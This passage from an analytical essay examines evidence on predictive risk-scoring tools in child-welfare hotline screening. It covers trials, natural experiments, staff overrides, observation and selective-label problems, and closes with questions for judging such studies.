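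The fall in new reports may mean that the children were safer, but some of it could come from placing more children in foster care, where they have less contact with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Hospital records would help show whether the children were safer, as they did in Colorado.

The comparison of morning and afternoon sessions is weaker than the abstract suggests. It describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the gap between the sessions before and after the tool arrived. But Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't tell the sessions apart before the launch because the timestamps were unreliable. They compared sessions after the launch instead, and their main regressions used 6,845 of about 130,000 observations. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. The sessions also received different kinds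 of reports. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences, but unrecorded ones might partly explain the small, temporary effects on low-risk reports.

In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in removals as well as in screening. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. For this estimate they had a comparison group, the abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever the score, so a general change in the county is less likely to explain the result.

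They also found that errors fell for both Black and white children, but they defined errors by later removals, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's earlier *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) has a similar weakness, because it counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action. By this measure, accuracy rose after the tool launched, but part of the gain faded.

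The least favourable result comes from *Routinized Deference* (2025), which uses national data. It finds that agencies that adopted predictive screening did not investigate more reports, and that a smaller share of their investigations confirmed maltreatment. The paper argues that staff with little time defer to the algorithm and that their agencies lose the ability to analyse cases. However, agencies choose whether to adopt a tool and may make other changes at the same time. For example, the county in Haim and Vaithianathan's study sends some families to an informal track that does not require a formal finding. An agency that expanded such a track could confirm fewer cases even if its staff judged them just as well.

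The federal Administration for Children and Families cites randomised trials and natural experiments in its guidance on these tools, so it matters who carried them out.

| Study | How the comparison arose | Main result | Developers' part in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | Random assignment of households | Fewer injuries, no more investigations | Supplied the scores and group assignments; two of them led the wider research programme |
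| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Random assignment of teams | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases; effect on harm unknown | None among the authors |
| Baron and colleagues | Random assignment | More foster care at the highest risk, fewer new reports | Unclear: Baron refers to "our model" |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon sessions | Small effects on low-risk reports, which faded | Vaithianathan develops such tools |
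| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after the launch | Narrower racial gaps | Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool |

Baron used the phrase in an interview in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Developers know their data well and can be excellent evaluators, but they have an interest in a good result, and evaluators choose which cases to include and which outcomes to emphasise. It helps to register these choices in advance and to use an outcome that the developers don't control.

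### When staff override the score

The Colorado trial also provides some evidence about overrides. Staff decided not to investigate some children who had the top score of 20. These children went on to suffer almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when staff couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 more when they could. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that staff with the score were better at judging which high-scoring children they could safely leave alone. Grimon and Mills conclude that compulsory investigations would have added little. They also simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than staff who had the tool.

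Haim and Vaithianathan reach nearly the opposite conclusion about their county, where they say a policy based on the score would have outperformed the staff. They judged decisions by later removals, the same outcome the model predicts, while Grimon and Mills used hospital records. Whether an override looks like a mistake can therefore depend on which measure is used.

Another natural experiment suggests that staff may close too many high-scoring reports. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the score at which the software preselects an investigation. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, but children just above the cut-off had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. The result applies to typical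 families near the cut-off, so it doesn't settle whether a screener should override the score when the riskiest relative is in prison.

Studies of judges give more reason to worry about discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing judges who received similar cases but released different shares of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking events.

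*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that discretion could add to racial disparity. Kentucky had made release without cash bail the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff decisions produced smaller racial gaps than simulated decisions by the tool alone.

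Decision-makers may accept a loss of accuracy to serve another goal. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame, so the judges may have knowingly put fairness ahead of prediction.

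In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read past cases with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although access to the patient's history did. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though both opinions came from the same X-ray. The radiologist and the AI were therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, which made their agreement weaker evidence than the radiologists assumed.

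Part of the contrast with Colorado may be explained by staff having information that the model lacks. Child-protection teams had a new allegation that wasn't among the model's inputs, while radiologists worked from the same image as the AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because bail judges in the same system varied widely in how well they used their discretion. An agency should therefore examine each decision-maker's override results, where there are enough cases, before it restricts overrides for everyone.

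### Why access might help if teams rarely change their minds

Wildeman's team found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In a trial in another Colorado county, access to a score seems to have reduced injuries. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because staff in both counties were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as those with high ones. Evidence from the trial suggests that staff chose better among children with similar scores, not that they followed the score.

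In a hypothetical example, two children each score 12. Without the tool, a team investigates the first child. With the tool, the team spends less time on the family histories and more on who has custody, and investigates the second child, who is in greater danger. The number of investigations and the average score of the investigated children stay the same, but harm falls.

A count of reversed decisions would miss the score's influence on discussion before the team had reached a decision. Such influence could easily have occurred in the trial county, where teams saw the score after hearing the allegation and then deliberated until they agreed. In Douglas County, teams had already made a preliminary decision when they saw the score.

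Changed attention would still have had to affect many decisions to explain the whole 21% reduction, which averaged 0.034 injury admissions per child. If access to the score led to an extra investigation for only 2% of children, roughly the share of decisions that changed in Douglas County, each one would have had to prevent 1.7 admissions, ten times the average number per child. If it led to an extra investigation for 10% of children, each one would have had to prevent 0.34 admissions, which is more plausible because some children in the trial went to hospital very often. But the county investigated only 30% of children, so the tool would have had to redirect a third of all its investigations.

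Differences between the sites may also matter. The trial county drew on about 170 staff, roughly four times as many as Douglas County, and usually had larger teams. Its staff may also have had more time to learn what the score was useful for, since the Douglas County recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced. But the estimated benefits did not grow during the trial.

Chance is also a plausible explanation for the different results. The injury result doesn't rule out an effect close to zero, and the Douglas County trial could have missed a useful effect. A study of this size is also more likely to produce a striking result when chance exaggerates the effect. The evidence suggests that access to the score probably helped in the trial county, but by less than 21%.

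Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, helped by reminding teams to think about the family's history. A county could test this by giving some teams a written reminder in place of a score. It could also randomly vary whether teams see the score before or after making a preliminary decision, and record the meetings in each group. If the score works by directing teams' attention, teams that see it early should discuss different things from teams that see it later, and make better choices, even if they rarely say they changed their minds.

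### What a trial of explanations would need

These trials randomised access to scores, so they can't show what explanations add. In *Better Together?*, neither group received reasons for individual scores. Everyone who saw a score could also see the predicted removal rate, which ranged from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20, so the trial can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the score. As in Douglas County, staff seem to have discussed only the score.

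If access to the score helped, reasons were not essential, though they might have increased or reduced the benefit. For example, if the score helped by freeing staff from searching old records, a list of contributing factors could draw them back to those records and away from the new allegation.

Haim and Vaithianathan come closest to testing a display. Their tool put each family in one of five coloured categories, and they compared families just above and just below each boundary. Staff investigated families just inside the red "very high" category more often than families just below it, in the orange "high" category, even though their predicted risk was almost the same. This suggests that a label can influence a decision without adding much information. But the number on the screen could also change at that boundary, so the label may not explain the difference. The result could also be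 chance, because the boundary between "very low" and "low" had the opposite effect and the other two had no clear effect.

A direct test would use the same model and compare showing staff the score alone with showing them the score and an explanation. It would need to be very large to measure harm to children. The Colorado trial, with 4,681 children, was barely large enough to detect the effect of providing a score. If an explanation added a quarter as much benefit, a trial with the same chance of detecting it would need about 16 times as many children, or roughly 75,000, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Several counties would have to run it together. A single county could more realistically measure whether the explanation helps staff find children with injuries, and use hospital records to check for serious harm.

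## What a field study can and cannot establish

In the Colorado trial, researchers could count children's injuries but had only written notes of what the teams said. In Douglas County, researchers recorded whole discussions but could not tell whether the children were better off. Readers can easily draw conclusions from either study that its design doesn't support.

### When staff know that researchers are watching

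In one of the filmed Douglas County meetings, someone asked whether the filming was part of the research. A colleague replied, "Yes, this is why they're watching us." Wildeman and colleagues accept that the camera may have changed how people behaved. But they think staff are unlikely to have censored themselves, because the staff didn't know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal interests.

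The small talk is weak evidence that the camera didn't affect how staff behaved. People can be relaxed about their hobbies and still be careful about the subject of the study, and staff could have guessed that the researchers were interested in the new score. If they thought the researchers wanted them to use it, they would have been more likely to open it on camera and less likely to dismiss it. The camera therefore casts more doubt on the finding that teams consulted the score as instructed than on the finding that they argued against it.

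The county could have checked for some effects of filming. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the evaluators asked it to record screening decisions and the start and end times of all team meetings, filmed or not. If filmed teams took longer or investigated more reports than unfilmed ones, the camera may have been the reason. Even if they didn't, the camera may have changed how staff talked.

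### Reasons that people give afterwards

Cheng and colleagues asked Allegheny staff about years-old decisions, and only after showing them the figures. Staff had made those decisions with the first version of the tool. By the time they were asked to explain them, they had spent more than two years using the second version, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduced in December 2018.

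An interviewer can reduce these problems by asking about a particular case within a day or two, before revealing any results, and comparing the answer with the files the worker opened. Documents written at the time also need checking. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* found that caseworkers' ratings often disagreed with their own notes on the same family. Interviews are good evidence of what workers believe about their decisions, but much weaker evidence of what caused them.

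### Which workplaces and workers get studied

Kawakami and colleagues found Allegheny County open to researchers. Agencies that are this open may be better run than others, or more confident in their tools. Researchers also have few agencies to choose from. StateScoop reported that representatives of 21 state and local child-welfare agencies attended a federal meeting on predictive models, but only four of the states represented had counties using them.

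Douglas County is unusual even among these. Its median household income was $109,292, and its 3.7% poverty rate was the lowest in Colorado. Teams in a poorer county, with more reports to get through, might have less time to question a score.

The child-welfare studies are also not fully independent of one another. The Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tools in Douglas County and the Colorado trial county, and its director, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development of Allegheny's. The model that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had 460 variables and about 221,519 training records, as did Douglas County's, so it may well be the same model. If staff in all these places ignore mid-range scores, they may be reacting to one way of designing and displaying scores.

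A field study's findings also depend on which workers the researcher observes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. A researcher who mostly shadowed senior staff would underestimate how closely decisions matched the scores overall, and the result could change as those workers retired.

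Researchers can't force an agency to let them in, but they can report which agencies refused and how the one that agreed differs from the rest. They can also look for a second site that differs in a way that should affect the results. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found that access to a score increased foster-care placements among the children at highest risk, whereas the Colorado trial found no increase in services for high-scoring children. Either result might not hold at another agency.

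### Tools and rules that change

Douglas County has updated its tool since the recordings, and Wildeman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later versions. The county's teams also began meeting online during the pandemic. From 2020 to 2025, the share of reports it investigated fell by 8–10%, as the agency tried to address the over-reporting of families of colour. Someone who compared decisions from 2019 and 2025 could easily attribute this fall to the tool.

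A change log would help researchers avoid this mistake, and the developers' monitoring system could provide part of one. The system calculates a 100-day average for each of the model's inputs and sends an alert if the average stays more than three standard deviations from its historical level for 30 days. A researcher could use these alerts to find out when the data changed. But the system can miss serious faults. The developers give the example of a database that accidentally swaps the codes for men and women, which leaves the average unchanged if half the people are men.

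Researchers should also avoid combining results from before and after an update unless they have checked that people used both versions in the same way. If the agency can't freeze the model during a study, observing a few more meetings after each update is an easy precaution.

### Data that nobody else can check

Once Wildeman's team destroys the Douglas County transcripts, as its agreement with the county requires, nobody can check whether the researchers overlooked a third changed decision or misread an ambiguous remark.

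The corrected Allegheny data show how much such checks can matter. One fault that county staff pointed out to Stapleton and colleagues was that the same child sometimes had more than one identification number. The researchers published a full reanalysis two days after receiving new files.

In the original data, the share of children investigated rose by about ten percentage points after the tool arrived. In the new data, the share barely changed, going from 50.5% to 50.2% for Black children and from 42.7% to 43.1% for white children. Readers could not have predicted from the original paper that this rise would disappear while the main finding about racial gaps held.

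When an agency can't release its data, it could let an outside researcher recode a random sample on the agency's computers before anyone deletes the files. The study team could also publish an anonymous table of each preliminary decision, score and final decision. A table for Douglas County would reveal little about any family and would let others recalculate how often teams there changed their decisions.

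### What the worker would have decided alone

To know whether a score or explanation changed a decision, researchers have to know what the worker would have decided without it. They can't learn this from cases in which teams chose not to consult the tool. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams investigated 46% of children when they used the score and 39% when they didn't, but they may have been more likely to use it for cases that already worried them.

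Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference, but not identify which decisions changed. Recording each team's preliminary decision shows which ones changed, provided that the team would have made the same preliminary decision without expecting a score. A team that expects a score may read the file more carefully, or less. Douglas County could test this by comparing the preliminary decisions of teams about to see a score with the final decisions of teams that never saw one. If the two groups investigated different shares of similar reports, expecting the score had probably affected the preliminary decisions.

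### Outcomes for cases nobody investigated

If staff close a report, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are visible. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some child welfare outcomes, such as foster placement, are visible only when staff have sent the report for investigation.

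In the Douglas County feasibility study, 27% of the children who scored 20 and whose reports the county had closed were the subject of another report and a placement within two years. The county learned about these children because somebody reported them again, but its records can't show how many of the other 73% were safe and how many were in danger that nobody reported. Unreported danger is a concern because *Better Together?* calculates from Californian data that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

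An investigation can also change the outcome. If a caseworker arranges treatment for a mother's addiction and the child stays safely at home, the score that prompted the investigation will look like a false alarm.

Standard statistical corrections give more weight to investigated cases that resemble the closed ones. They can't work if staff never investigate a certain kind of report, because there are no similar investigated cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with consistent expert decisions, for instance by treating a case as low-risk if experts would reliably close it. This method can mislead if the experts are all wrong in the same way.

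*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers instead. In an invented example, two teams each receive 1,000 similar reports. The first investigates 300 and finds maltreatment in 90, while the second investigates 500 and finds it in 110. The second team finds 20 more cases in 200 more investigations, so the maltreatment rate is about 10% among the reports that only the second team would investigate.

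This assumes that the second team would have investigated everything the first did, and that both are equally good at recognising maltreatment. It also gives no information about the 500 or so reports that neither team would investigate. Hospital records can fill some of this gap, because doctors record injuries whatever the agency decides, but the records miss harm that never brings a child to hospital.

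### The Douglas County regression

Wildeman's team supported its reading of the transcripts with a statistical test. If *p* is the probability that a team investigates a report, the test estimates *b* in

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × score.

The estimate of *b* was −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. The researchers treated this as confirmation that scores did not lead staff to reconsider, apart from isolated cases. But the 95% confidence interval is

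−0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about −0.10 to 0.06.

The odds of an investigation are e^(10*b*) times as large for a report that scores ten points higher, and this factor could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 1.8. If teams investigated half of the reports with a score of 5, the data would be compatible with their investigating as few as 27% of those with a score of 15, or as many as 64%. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable association in either direction.

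The limits are approximate because the published figures are rounded; a p-value of 0.72 implies an estimate closer to −0.015. The true uncertainty may also be greater, since the same people decided on about five reports in each meeting and the paper mentions no adjustment for this. The paper also doesn't give the number of reports that had scores.

The test can't show whether teams in the recorded meetings decided as staff had before the tool arrived or made decisions unrelated to the score. According to the county's earlier records, staff without the tool investigated 46% of children who would have scored 1 and less than 60% of those who would have scored 20. If the log-odds rose steadily between these points, *b* would have been at most about 0.03, which is well inside the interval.

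Even a clear association would not have shown that seeing the score affected anyone. Staff investigated somewhat more high-scoring children before they had a score to look at, presumably because they were reading many of the same records that the model used. To isolate the effect of the display, a researcher would have to calculate scores for the teams that didn't see them and compare

*b*(score shown) − *b*(score hidden).

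If each estimate had a standard error of 0.04, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, and its 95% interval would be ±0.11. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many reports. Even then, the comparison would miss cases where the score changed a team's choice among children with similar scores.

The transcripts record the decisions made before and after the score appeared, so they are better evidence than the regression that teams rarely changed their minds in these meetings. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were more careful about a similar problem in Allegheny County, warning that they probably had too few cases to detect changes in screeners' consistency within age or racial groups.

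### How something happens and how often

Ethnographers answer complaints about small samples by pointing out that a case can show how something happens even if it can't show how often. In Douglas County, a score of 16 revived one caseworker's doubt about a child's cuts. That case is enough to show that a score can reopen a question without adding any new facts.

This reply doesn't hold when a researcher writes "usually" or "rarely", or recommends a policy whose value depends on numbers. Kawakami and colleagues expect the problems they found to be "not uncommon" in other public agencies. They may well be right, but visits to one hotline can't establish how common the problems are elsewhere. Similarly, "rarely" fairly describes the recorded Douglas County meetings, but applying it to the county's meetings today is a guess.

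Claims about how something happens have limits too, because the process may depend on conditions missing elsewhere. A caseworker's doubt may have no effect if they decide alone or have no time to reopen the file. A good case study therefore describes these conditions so that researchers can look for the same process at another site. Kawakami and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind when they found that parts of Saxena's framework, based on an agency with simpler tools, also fitted the Allegheny hotline. Transparency was a bigger issue at the hotline because its model was much more complex.

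### Combining logs, observation and experiments

The national records behind *Routinized Deference* cover far more decisions than any ethnographer could watch, but they contain no conversations that could show staff deferring to a score. The Douglas County transcripts show staff resisting the scores, but only in one county. Neither study refutes the other. Recordings of staff conversations at several of the agencies in the national data would help show whether deference is the right explanation.

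The methods work best together when researchers use one to choose what to examine with another. For example, a researcher could draw 60 overrides at random from an agency's logs and reconstruct each one by interviewing the worker within two days. If 15 depended on something a caller had said, the researcher could estimate from the random sample that 25% of all overrides did, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The researcher would also learn from the interviews how the calls affected those overrides.

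To test an explanation display, an agency could randomly assign it to some teams, log who opened it, and film a random selection of meetings in each group. If outcomes improved but hardly anyone opened the explanation, the researchers should suspect chance or some other difference between the groups. If people opened and discussed the explanation but outcomes stayed the same, the recordings might show whether they had misunderstood it or already knew the information in it.

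Combining several methods doesn't remove an error they share. If logs, interviews and outcome data all come from an agency that misidentifies some children, they may be consistent and still be wrong.

### Questions for judging a study

1. Did the researchers study an explanation, or only a score or recommendation?
2. Which version of the tool did people use, and what else changed during the study?
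3. Which agencies and workers refused to take part, and how might they differ from those who agreed?
4. What did participants think the researchers hoped to see? Would trying to please them make the main result more likely or less?
5. How soon after a decision did the researchers ask about it, and had they already revealed any results?
6. How do the researchers know what people would have decided without the tool or explanation?
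7. Which cases have no known outcome, and could the agency's own actions have produced the outcomes that are known?
8. If the study found "no effect", how large an effect would still be compatible with the data?
9. Do the authors claim that something can happen or that it often does, and did they choose their cases in a way that supports the claim?
10. Has anyone outside the team checked the data or the coding?
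11. What would the researchers have observed if their explanation were wrong, and did they look for it?
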